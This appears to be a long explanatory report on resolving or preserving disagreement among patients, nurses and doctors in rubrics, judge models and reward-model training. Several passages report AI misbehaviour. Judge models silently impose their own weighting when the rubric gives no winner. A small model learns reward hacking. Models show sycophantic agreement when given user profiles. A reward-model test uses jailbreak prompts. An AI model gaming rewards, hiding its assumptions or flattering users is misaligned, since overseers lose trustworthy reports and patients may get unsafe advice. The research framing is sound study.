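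They accept that some decisions need a single outcome, and compare the problem to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and records the dissenting opinions for later judges to consult. The hospital could similarly send the patient one reply and keep the doctors' objection on file, though the doctors would still be overruled on that reply. The options below differ mostly in whose view is overruled and in whether anyone reading the score can tell.

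### One named expert decides

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach a course on evaluating AI products, and Shankar also led the EvalGen study. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, they advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" with the final word on quality. The expert can listen to others, but the team doesn't have to reconcile conflicting labels or wait for everyone to agree. If a team feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction, Husain and Shankar suspect the product's scope is too broad. They present this advice as opinion about what works in most cases.

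The entry in the hospital's rubric might read:

> Replies about side effects list every symptom that needs urgent care, even if this takes more than 120 words. The medical director decided this because a missed warning can do more harm than an extra phone call.

The expert usually belongs to one of the groups that disagree. A hospital would probably appoint a doctor, who could then overrule nine people, including all the patients. Even an expert who tries to be fair may judge replies differently from the people who receive them.

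In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly one person's judgments can substitute for another's. They used the MultiPref dataset, in which people rated pairs of AI answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose the better answer overall. The researchers counted an answer as the winner if it was better on at least one quality and worse on none. When they applied this rule to a person's own ratings, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average ratings of the other three people instead, it contradicted the choice in 28.8 percent. Using just one other person's ratings raised the rate by about as much.

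People may have adjusted their own ratings to fit their overall choice, which would make the 0.6 percent look better than it should. Still, with the same rule and the same qualities, using a different person's ratings reversed more than a quarter of the results.

Husain and Shankar allow exceptions, such as large organizations and products that serve several cultures. The hospital arguably qualifies, because its patients, nurses and doctors use the replies for different purposes. When a team has several raters, hamel.dev recommends that they label the same examples separately and work out which part of the rubric caused each disagreement. The team then adds a definition, rule or example and relabels the affected outputs. The expert decides only if people still disagree, and the team records the reason. By then the expert has much less to decide and knows what the others think.

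### A vote decides

A vote gives every participant the same say. If the hospital had announced beforehand that it would accept any criterion with 70 percent support, the word limit would now go in:

> The reply is under 120 words. Nine of the 12 participants accepted this criterion: all 4 patients, all 4 nurses and 1 of the 4 doctors.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a large scale in *CoVal*, but selected criteria by average rating instead of by vote. They made two rubrics for each of 986 prompts, using criteria that people in OpenAI's survey had rated or written. The full rubric keeps an average of 15.4 criteria, some of them contradictory. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion discourages religious commentary and another asks for Islamic context. The core rubric keeps at most four highly rated criteria that don't conflict.

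In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The researchers combined these rankings and compared them with the rubrics' scores. The full version put 75 percent of pairs of answers in the same order as the combined ranking, and the core version 76 percent, so removing the less popular and conflicting criteria did not reduce agreement with that ranking. But the combined ranking is an average, so this comparison may barely change if the core version works less well for a minority. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

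As with a Delphi threshold, the result also depends on how many people from each group take part. The hospital could protect small groups by also requiring support from at least half of each group, but then any group could block a criterion, and the rubric would probably have no criterion for length.

A better safeguard is to restrict what people vote on. The person accountable for safety sets the requirements that no vote can remove, and the participants vote on the rest. The hospital still has to argue about whether the list of urgent symptoms should be one of those requirements, but it does so openly.

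### Leaving disputed criteria out

The hospital could also drop length and the list of symptoms from the rubric and keep only the criteria that all twelve participants accept. Nobody could then complain that the score favored the other side, and raters would make fewer contested judgments.

Some evidence suggests that dropping criteria can improve a rubric. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) derived rubrics from people's choices between pairs of responses, then dropped any criterion on which the preferred response didn't score higher often enough. Judge models using the remaining criteria picked the preferred response in 68.6 percent of pairs, up from 65.0 percent with the full set. The researchers mention brevity as a criterion that might distinguish many pairs but match people's choices only about half the time.

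However, a criterion could win half the time either because people don't care about it or because half of them want the opposite of what the other half want. If six of the hospital's participants always chose the shorter reply and the other six always chose the longer one, this test would drop the length criterion, even though it mattered most to them.

Dropping disputed criteria also gives the remaining criteria more influence. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined how three university students of Korean language and literature scored 30 essays on a rubric of 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. School students wrote six of the essays, and language models from around 2024 wrote the other 24. The models' essays scored 71.79 on average, and the school students' essays scored 53.44.

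Two formal criteria, correct spelling and an appropriate register, accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7 percent of the gap. Every rating of a model's essay reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 of the 72 ratings did so for register. The students had the highest or joint highest average on three other criteria, but the readers agreed only weakly about those:

| Criterion | Models' average minus students' average |
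|---|---|
| Correct spelling | +4.72 |
| Appropriate register | +3.47 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |

If the rubric had left out the last three because readers disagreed, the gap would have widened from 18.35 to about 23.3 points, even though fewer points would have been available in total. The models would have looked even better without anyone changing their opinion of any essay.

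There is good reason to treat the creativity scores as uncertain, but removing them makes the comparison look more certain than it is. Someone who favors dropping them could argue that when readers barely agree on which essay is creative, the score mostly reflects the reader. The students' lead on those criteria could also be luck, since there were only six student essays. And the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models, which may have influenced what they looked for.

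The hospital has the same problem. Without the two disputed criteria, the short and full drafts about dizziness both get full marks for correct advice. If the hospital then added a criterion for spelling, the assistant would probably always meet it, and the average score would rise, but nobody could learn from it whether the replies were too long. Dropping a criterion makes more sense when no group defends it, or when people still can't apply it after several rewrites. The rubric should list what the hospital removed and why, so that nobody assumes the participants considered length unimportant.

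### A shared minimum, with the rest reported by group

The hospital can instead keep the disputed criteria but not add them up. The rubric would have two parts:

| Part of the rubric | Criterion | Short draft | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply must pass | The advice is medically correct | Yes | Yes |
| Every reply must pass | The main instruction comes in the first two sentences | Yes | Yes |
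| Reported separately | The reply is under 120 words (patients, nurses and one doctor) | Yes | No |
| Reported separately | The reply lists every urgent symptom (three doctors) | No | Yes |

The first part rules out replies that all twelve consider unacceptable. The second shows the manager what each group would lose if a version were released. For example, a new version might pass the minimum on all 20 test messages, meet the word limit on 18 and list every urgent symptom on seven, differences that a single average would hide.

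Reporting results by group can also reveal a consistent bias. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI feedback on proposed US regulations, compares the points that language models make with those of real commenters on the same subject, and reports agreement separately for each stakeholder group. Agreement was lowest for labor groups in eight of ten comparisons, and lower for labor than for industry in all ten. A developer who saw only the overall rate of agreement would miss this pattern.

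This option works badly if the groups agree on very little. Both drafts pass the hospital's minimum, so the minimum doesn't settle the argument about length, and the manager still has to choose. A manager in a hurry may average the two disputed criteria, which hides the trade-off again. The hospital can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what happens when a version does well for one group and badly for another. For example, it might require the manager to write down which group's result counted for more and why.

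The hospital should also avoid rewriting disputed criteria just to make judge models agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that rewrites the parts of a rubric on which judge models disagree most. The judges then agreed more with each other, but not with people. The procedure stops after one round of rewriting and reports any remaining disagreement, which is sensible for the hospital too.

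### Separate weights for each group

If the hospital wants a score, it can calculate one for each group. For example, the patients and nurses could keep the weights from the first rubric, 0.3 for the word limit and 0.2 for the list of symptoms, and the doctors could swap them.

| Weights | Short draft | Full draft |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' and nurses' | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Doctors' | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Everyone can now see that the groups agree on what the drafts contain but disagree about what matters most. If the release rule requires a score of at least 0.75 from every group, both drafts fail, and the hospital knows it needs a different kind of draft.

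To combine the scores, the hospital must also decide how much each group counts. If the doctors' score has weight d, the short draft gets 0.8 − 0.1d and the full draft gets 0.7 + 0.1d, so the full draft wins only if d is more than half. If the three groups count equally, d is one third and the short draft wins by 0.767 to 0.733.

Choices other than equal shares are also defensible. The hospital has far more patients than doctors, so shares based on group size would give the doctors almost no influence. *DOCKET* gives equal weight to the types of commenter it simulates, and notes that weighting them by their share of real comments would give individual citizens about 60 percent of the total.

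A judge model that gives a single overall score weighs the stakeholder groups without showing how. Assigning numbers to people's priorities makes the weighting visible, even if the numbers seem arbitrary. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that asking such a judge many times and averaging the scores doesn't remove the hidden weighting. The average is steadier, but it still reflects the balance the judge tends to apply. Checklists don't remove the problem either if a single item covers several people's needs.

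Judge models differ in this balance. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated how much various qualities contributed to judges' overall verdicts. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma-4-31B ranked instruction-following above correctness. The hospital would want neither priority for advice about blood pressure tablets.

Many rubric writers avoid the question by weighting every criterion equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had a language model compare criteria in pairs and calculated weights from its answers. These weights predicted people's preferences up to 5.79 percent better than equal weights. But the paper warns that a model may lack the knowledge to set weights in fields such as healthcare, and suggests including comparisons by experts. In the hospital, patients would need to make those comparisons too, because medical expertise alone can't determine what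 matters to a patient.

People probably don't know whether they want a weight of 0.30 or 0.35, and a group that expects to lose has a reason to exaggerate. The hospital can ask for a range of acceptable weights instead of a single number.

### Withholding a verdict when the weights conflict

Suppose the hospital is comparing two new replies. Reply A gives the warning signs but is long and formal. Reply B is brief and kind but leaves them out. If the warning signs have weight w, then brevity and kindness together have weight 1 − w. A scores w and B scores 1 − w, so A leads by:

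w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1

The patients accept any w from 0.30 to 0.45, and the doctors accept any w from 0.55 to 0.70.

| Group | Lowest w | Highest w | A's lead | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.40 to −0.10 | B |
| Doctors | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.10 to +0.40 | A |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 to +0.40 | None |

Each group has a clear winner, but the two groups' weights together don't determine one. Taking the midpoint wouldn't help, because the replies tie at w = 0.5 and neither group accepts that weight.

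Pan and colleagues turn this into a general rule. For two responses, let x be the list of differences between their scores on each criterion, and let W be the set of all weights that the rubric permits. The rule finds the smallest and largest possible lead:

smallest lead = min over w in W of w · x

largest lead = max over w in W of w · x

If both are above zero, the first response wins. If both are below zero, the second wins. Otherwise the winner depends on the choice of weights, and the rubric doesn't support either response. A third reply that gave the warning signs and was also brief and kind would beat both A and B at every weight the two groups accept.

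The hospital could write:

> Use any weight on warning signs from 0.30 to 0.70. If the winning reply changes within that range, record "no verdict" and send both replies to a member of staff.

When the rubric gives no verdict, someone still has to answer the patient. The hospital's staff already check every draft, so passing them the difficult ones adds some work but no new step. For a release decision, "no verdict" could mean keeping the current version until someone makes a case for the new one.

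The hospital can also add a rule that settles the comparison, as long as it records the addition. It might use the doctors' weights whenever a message mentions a symptom that could be dangerous and the patients' weights otherwise. A would then win for the message about dizziness, and B might win for a question about parking or opening hours. This could satisfy more people than using the same weights for every message, because the doctors are mainly worried about messages that mention such symptoms.

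Another way to choose is to measure how much the losing side gives up. Xu and colleagues suggest calculating how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model that followed the minority's preferences. Here, sending B leaves the doctors between 0.10 and 0.40 points worse off by their own weights, and sending A leaves the patients worse off by exactly the same amount. Even if the amounts differed, they would be hard to compare, because nobody knows whether a tenth of a point means as much to a patient as to a doctor.

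### How often a verdict is missing, and what adding weights costs

Pan and colleagues tested the rule on HUMAINE, a collection of comparisons in which people judged AI answers on four criteria and chose an overall winner. They began with the strictest version, which requires an answer to be better on at least one criterion and worse on none to win. It decided 78.0 percent of 30,425 comparisons and withheld a verdict on the rest.

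They then required each weight to lie between 0.20 and 0.40, which decided another 756 comparisons, or about 2.5 percent of the total. Excluding comparisons in which the person had no overall preference, 3.9 percent of the new decisions contradicted the person's overall choice, compared with 0.9 percent of the decisions under the strict rule.

Raising the maximum weight for safety can protect it. With the limits of 0.20 and 0.40, an answer that wins on three criteria and loses only on safety always leads by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If safety can weigh as much as 0.55, the other three criteria may add up to only 0.45, and the lead can fall to −0.10, so the rule gives no verdict. This change withheld 238 decisions and avoided 14 errors. A safer answer still doesn't automatically win, so the change isn't a veto. Pan and colleagues say that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules,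 so the hospital should put anything it would never trade away in the shared minimum.

Participants' choices between replies can supply the ranges. If a patient prefers B to A, 2w − 1 must be below zero, so her w is below 0.5. Suppose she also prefers A to a reply that is brief but curt, which scores 0.5 for brevity and kindness and 0 for warning signs. Then w must be greater than 0.5 × (1 − w), so it is above 0.33. These two choices put her w between 0.33 and 0.5 without her having to name a number.

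Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 people from MultiPref, using up to four of each person's earlier choices. For 78 of them, some set of weights fitted all the choices. The lack of a fit for the other two suggests either a mistake or priorities that weights can't express. Using the resulting ranges of weights, the researchers decided 110 more new comparisons than they had with the strict rule, but 16 of the 106 decisions that could be checked against a clear preference were wrong. That 15 percent error rate is too high for the hospital to rely on a few choices without checking the results.

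### Judge models that pick a winner anyway

A rubric that leaves the winner undecided works only if the judge follows it. Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for cases where a judge picks a winner the rubric doesn't support, without stating what it added. They built a test, TradeoffBench, to measure how often this happens.

The test uses simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, so that software can check every answer. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In 2,566 of the 4,200 pairs of answers, one answer passed every criterion the other passed and at least one more. In 289 pairs, both answers passed the same criteria. In the remaining 1,345, each answer passed at least one criterion that the other failed.

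In the main experiment, the judges received a list of which answer had won each criterion, but not the answers themselves. A rule banned weights, priorities and majority voting, so "underdetermined" was the only correct response to the 1,345 conflicts. Six open-weight models, with any reasoning mode switched off, judged all the clear wins and ties correctly but picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the conflicts.

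The researchers then swapped the order of the two answers. The judges often changed their choice, but 577 times a judge picked the same answer in both orders. In all 577 cases, the judge picked the answer that had won more criteria, even though the instructions banned deciding by majority vote. If the hospital's rubric had three criteria about style and one about safety, a judge with this habit could prefer a pleasant reply that left out a warning.

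Other versions of the test varied the model, the material and the instructions:

| What the judge received | Judge | Winners picked when the rubric supported none |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion results and an explicit rule, reasoning off | Six open-weight models | 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 |
| Criterion results and an explicit rule, reasoning on | Three open-weight models | 2 of 9,720 |
| The answers themselves and an explicit rule | GPT-6.1-sol | 0 of 400 |
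| The answers themselves, with no rule for trade-offs | GPT-6.1-sol | 176 of 400 |
| MultiPref answers and an explicit rule | GPT-6.1-sol | 16 of 45 |

Models that reason before answering almost never broke the explicit rule, so the first row is weak evidence of how a current reasoning model would behave with clear instructions. Without a rule for trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 44 percent of the conflicts. That is understandable when nobody has specified how to handle a conflict, but in 119 of the 400 cases (29.8 percent) it picked a winner without stating its assumptions, which is a bigger problem.

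The result in the last row has a different cause. The row covers answers where four people agreed on which was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was more harmless, but these qualities favored different answers. The judge applied the rule correctly but rated the qualities differently from the people, so it found a clear winner where their ratings conflicted. Better instructions about trade-offs can't fix this difference in ratings.

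TradeoffBench's tasks are artificial, and the figures don't show how often real rubrics leave a winner undecided. They do support having the hospital's judge model score each criterion separately and applying the weights with a few lines of code, so that the judge can't add its own weights. The hospital should still compare some of the judge's criterion scores with those given by its patients, nurses and doctors.

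### Choosing by cause and stakes

No option is best for every disagreement. A vote is a quick way to choose a greeting but a poor way to decide whether to include a warning. The hospital can judge the stakes by asking what would happen to a patient if the losing side were right. No option makes sense until the hospital has corrected mistakes and clarified the wording.

| Cause of the disagreement | Little harm if the choice is wrong | Serious harm if the choice is wrong |
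|---|---|---|
| Rater error | Correct the label | Correct it and check similar labels for the same mistake |
| Unclear wording | Rewrite the criterion and vote again | Rewrite it, try it on borderline drafts and relabel those it affects |
| Missing information | Supply it, or let the named expert decide without it | Supply it, and give no verdict until then |
| Different expectations of how a criterion works | Try it on a few drafts, then vote | Test it before it affects a release |
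| Different goals | Use separate weights, or report by group | Put safety requirements in the shared minimum, and give no verdict where the remaining weights conflict |
| Different taste | Vote, or let one person choose | Check the cause again, because someone probably expects harm |

The table is a judgment based on the arguments above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The evidence is probably strongest for supplying missing information first, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed much more often when a conversation lacked context.

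The disagreement over the word limit has mixed causes. Two doctors expect patients to forget the symptoms, which the hospital can test. The third has a different goal, a written warning. If the doctors are right, a patient could miss a symptom that needs urgent care. But a longer reply isn't necessarily safer, because if the patients are right, some people will stop reading a 220-word reply before they reach the symptoms.

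The medical director could therefore require replies about side effects to list every urgent symptom until the test is finished. The main instruction would come first so that people who stop reading early still see it. The word limit would apply to other messages. If the test favors short replies, the hospital could attach the leaflet to each one, which would provide the written warning the third doctor wants without lengthening the message.

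### Recording the dissent and the reasons

Whichever option the hospital chooses, it needs a record that someone who wasn't there can understand. For the word limit, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Replies about side effects are under 120 words |
| Status | Deferred: the software counts the words but gives no points for them |
| Votes | Patients 4 to 0 in favor, nurses 4 to 0 in favor, doctors 3 to 1 against |
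| Reasons for | Long replies are tiring when you are ill, and a nurse will phone the same day |
| Reasons against | Patients may forget the urgent symptoms, and the reply is the hospital's written warning |
| Rule for now | List every urgent symptom, at any length, with the main instruction first |
| Decision | Made by the medical director, with the date and the reason |
| Added assumptions | For side effects, completeness matters more than length |
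| Reopen when | The memory test is finished, or after six months |

"Deferred" and "rejected" should be separate categories, as they were when OpenAI reviewed its proposals. A deferred criterion needs a date or an event that triggers another review, or it will in practice be rejected. The hospital should also keep the original labels and each group's scores with the decision, so that a later team can apply a different rule without collecting them again.

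The participants voted privately, so the record should give totals for each group and leave out names. With only four people in a group, a distinctive reason can still identify the person who wrote it. Before sharing the record, the hospital should show participants the wording and let them correct any summary of their views.

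## What resolved and preserved disagreement do to a trained model

The hospital has a rubric and a record of who objected to it. It may also want to train the assistant on its participants' choices between drafts. Even if it keeps every vote, the trained assistant may write almost only the kind of reply the majority preferred, because the steps that turn the votes into a finished model can remove the disagreement the hospital preserved.

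### How a reward model learns from a split vote

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons using the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns the gap between two scores into the chance that someone prefers one output to the other. For the two drafts about dizziness, with scores r_short and r_full, the formula is:

P(short preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_short − r_full)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the labels as closely as possible.

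The participants first split eight to four in favor of the short draft. If the hospital stores only the majority label, the best fit is a 100 percent chance of choosing the short draft, as if all twelve had agreed. No finite gap gives exactly 100 percent, so training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it, such as a limit on training time. If the hospital keeps the vote shares, the best fit is a chance of 8 in 12, which gives a modest gap:

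r_short − r_full = ln(8 / 4) = ln 2 = 0.69

Twelve separate votes produce the same gap as one label of "67 percent short".

The gap preserves the vote shares but not the kind of disagreement that produced them. It would also be 0.69 if all twelve people were nearly indifferent and each picked the short draft two times out of three. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize the Bradley-Terry model for this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, since the model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

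### How 67 percent becomes 99.9 percent

Developers then train the assistant to write replies that get high scores. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, since the assistant could otherwise drift towards strange outputs that happen to score well. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best balance between reward and penalty is a model that produces each reply with a probability proportional to:

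(probability in the original model) × exp(reward / β)

If the assistant starts out writing short and full drafts equally often, a gap of 0.69 leads it to write exp(0.69 / β) short drafts for every full one. The last column of the table assumes that training on the majority label stopped at a gap of 5.

| β | Short drafts per full draft, vote shares kept | Share of short drafts, vote shares kept | Share of short drafts, majority label |
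|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the replies match the votes. At β = 0.1 the assistant writes a full draft about once in a thousand replies, even though the hospital kept every doctor's vote. Developers have other reasons for choosing β, such as how much they trust the reward model, so the replies would match the votes only by chance or if developers chose β for that purpose.

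Training methods that score each output against the average for the same message can also remove the effect of the smaller gap. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version that divides each output's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two short and two full drafts, the short ones get about +1 and the full ones about −1, whether the gap between their rewards was 0.69 or 5. Training then pushes the assistant towards short drafts as hard on a message that split the participants eight to four as on one where they all agreed, although the penalty can still limit how far the assistant moves.

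Matching the votes isn't obviously a good aim either. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a model's outputs match the distribution of human answers, and the assistant at β = 1 would do perfectly on that measure. But it chooses at random, without knowing who prefers what. A randomly chosen participant would get the draft they prefer only 56 percent of the time:

(8/12 × 8/12) + (4/12 × 4/12) = 0.56

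If the assistant always wrote short drafts, the figure would be 67 percent. Random variety makes sense when people want a range of answers, but a patient gets only one reply.

### Why the reward can differ from the average benefit

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what ordinary reward models learn when people's choices depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example. The model is given the fact that someone chose the full draft, but not that the person was a doctor.

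They prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs of outputs compared equally often, the reward model ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, the average chance that an output beats each other output. This gives the same ranking as the Borda voting rule. With only two drafts, the reward model ranks the one with more votes higher.

Votes don't measure how much people care. Suppose the short draft about dizziness is 1 point better than the full one for each of the eight people who prefer it, and 6 points worse for each of the other four. Sending the short draft changes the total by 8 − 24 = −16, so the full draft does more good on average, but the reward model scores the short one higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a college advice chatbot stops mentioning a grant for low-income students because most students who rate it are well off.

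With three or more drafts, the reward model can even rank one draft first when another has the highest average benefit and a majority prefers it to each alternative. Suppose the hospital adds a medium-length draft to the two about swollen ankles. Seven participants prefer short to medium and medium to full, while the other five prefer medium to full and full to short.

| Draft | Benefit to each of the seven | Benefit to each of the five | Average benefit | Average share of votes against the other drafts |
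|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 4 | 7.5 | 58% |
| Medium | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 71% |
| Full | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 21% |

The short draft beats each of the others by seven votes to five, but the medium draft comes first overall because it beats the full one by twelve to zero. If the hospital had left out the full draft, the short one would have come first. The choice of sample drafts therefore affects the reward as well as the criteria people think of.

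The seven could also change the result by voting dishonestly. If they claimed to prefer the full draft to the medium one, the medium draft's average would fall to 42 percent and the short draft would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to vote dishonestly, though this matters only if they care about the trained model and can guess how the others will vote.

Reward learning agrees with average benefit in some cases, for example when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every output. This is plausible for random slips, but less so for brevity, because the people who gain most from short drafts tend to lose most from full ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, so the hospital would have to ask people how much better one draft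 is than another.

It isn't clear that average benefit should decide the matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the few people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their proofs show which rule reward learning follows, but the hospital still has to decide whether it wants that rule.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts the probability of each of several possible scores.

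They tested both on a public dataset in which half the comparisons had been labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They combined the halves without including the labeling goal in the data, so that goal was the hidden context. Then they gave the reward models pairs of replies to *jailbreak* prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. One reply in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

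| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with people on which reply is more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged near its bottom | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

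Judging each reply by a score near the bottom of its predicted range, the lowest 1 percent, made the harmful reply win less often, because it penalizes replies that are good by one standard and bad by another. Predicting a range without this step made the harmful reply win more often than with the ordinary model. The step helped the mean-and-variance version less, reducing the harmful reply's win rate from 30.5 to 20.3 percent.

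The experiment tested reward models but did not use them to train a chatbot. The disagreement was also between two labeling goals, so it may be easier to detect than one between patients and doctors who are all trying to answer the same question.

A cautious score also favors replies that nobody strongly dislikes. The short draft about dizziness had a mean rating of 4.0, despite the doctors' low ratings, and a standard deviation of 1.4. If the hospital scored drafts at one standard deviation below the mean, this one would get 2.6 and rank below a draft that all twelve rated 3. That may be right when the four doctors think a warning is missing, but it would be a poor way to choose a greeting.

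Fang and colleagues found a flaw in reward models that predict a mean and a variance. If you double every mean and every standard deviation, the predicted votes stay the same, so comparisons alone can't show how large the disagreement about an output is. To fix this, they add two *anchors*, labels that record whether each output passes a low and a high quality threshold.

For example, the hospital could set the thresholds at 2 for "acceptable" and 4 for "good". Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, a draft that 84 percent of people consider at least acceptable and 16 percent consider good has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures for a second draft are 69 and 31 percent, its mean is also 3, but its standard deviation is 2. The two drafts are equally good on average, but people disagree twice as much about the second.

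Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with split votes. They generated the anchor labels with an existing reward model or with judge models, so the anchors contain no human disagreement of their own. The table shows how often small reward models trained on one of the datasets, MultiPref, gave the higher score to the preferred response in two standard tests:

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench | PPE-P |
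|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% |
| Vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| Vote shares, predicting a mean and a variance | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| The same, with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% |

Anchors helped considerably on RewardBench, but on PPE-P plain vote shares did better than the anchored version. Majority labels did better than plain vote shares on RewardBench and worse on PPE-P, so these results don't support a general claim that keeping the votes makes a reward model more accurate.

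The researchers then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with these kinds of reward models and scored its answers with a larger one. The answers soon got worse when the reward came from majority labels or from the mean-and-variance model without anchors. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. They report no rapid decline with plain vote shares, and the anchored versions stayed stable and scored well throughout.

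This experiment with a trained model is evidence that how developers handle disagreement can affect the quality of the model's answers. But a single reward model judged those answers, so the experiment can't show whether people with minority preferences were better off.

### Rewards for particular people and groups

Another approach gives the reward model the missing context. Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced an early version, *jury learning*, in 2022. They trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a comment, then let developers choose a jury by specifying what kinds of people should be on it. The system used the jurors' predicted votes to reach a verdict. In a field test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14 percent of the classifications. The method preserves disagreement among the predicted raters, then resolves it through a choice of jury that others can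 see and dispute.

A group-conditioned reward model also takes the rater's group as input, so a draft's score depends on the message, the draft and whether the rater is a patient, nurse or doctor. Developers can train a separate assistant for each group, or one assistant that receives the user's group along with the message. Xu and colleagues also mention MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a single model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In the swollen ankles example, if the seven and the five were the groups, this rule would choose the medium draft, because its lowest benefit to either group is 5, while the lowest for each of the other drafts is 4.

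If the hospital's assistant conditioned on the user's group, it would always use the patients' reward, because every reply goes to a patient, and the doctors' objections would have no effect. The method suits disagreements between users who can each have their own answer, such as people who want different amounts of detail from a search assistant.

Another problem with conditioning a model on a person's group is stereotyping, because people in a group differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers that reflected different values. Within every country, many people leaned towards traditional values and many towards secular ones, so a model that used only a person's country would be wrong about many people. Similarly, one of the hospital's four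 doctors came to accept the 120-word limit. An obvious alternative is to condition on what people say they want instead of on their group, for example by letting each patient choose short or full replies.

Group-conditioned models also need more data. The hospital's twelve participants produced 240 labels for 20 drafts, but the four people in each group produced only 80. Developers can reduce the problem by training most of the model on everyone's labels and only a small adjustment on each group's labels. That won't help if the four doctors are unusual, because the adjustment will reflect their habits.

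### Agreeing with each user too much

A model that adapts to each user may also agree with things it should correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this with 3,298 messages from particular invented users, written to invite the model's agreement. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement only if it endorsed a claim that called for correction, or failed to challenge it enough.

Researchers gave 14 models the same messages with and without a paragraph describing the user. A matching description raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different user made little difference. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the matching description from the message, the total rise was only 2.42 points.

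The experiment used synthetic users and put descriptions in the prompt instead of training group-conditioned models, so it shows a related risk but not how large that risk would be for the hospital. The likely failure is that an assistant adapts too much. If a patient's profile says she dislikes medicines, it might accept her plan to stop taking her tablets.

A second experiment did involve training. The researchers had a language model write rubrics for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. Some rubrics rewarded agreement anyway. The one for social harmony had the judge favor answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that emphasized either a value or its opposite.

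After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained with the opposite values. The rate was higher with the emphasized value in all 20 pairs, and the average gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to almost 3 points. The researchers had selected values likely to cause the problem, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects. The experiment shows that training on a criterion most people would approve of can make a model agree too readily, but it does not show how often this happens in products.

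Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for correction. The hospital could go further and let the profile affect only length and tone, so that a patient who prefers short replies gets the same instruction about her tablets.

Finally, giving each group its own reward could weaken common safety limits. A group that dislikes warnings could end up with an assistant that leaves them out. This concern is theoretical, since none of the experiments above trained a group-conditioned model and tested its safety. The usual response is to keep a shared minimum and let groups differ only above it. Because the hospital recorded the reasons behind its labels, it could also train one reward model on safety judgments from all groups and another on style preferences. Combining the two explicitly would avoid the mixture of goals that led Siththaranjan and colleagues'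 ordinary reward model to favor harmful replies.

### What happened when developers asked the public

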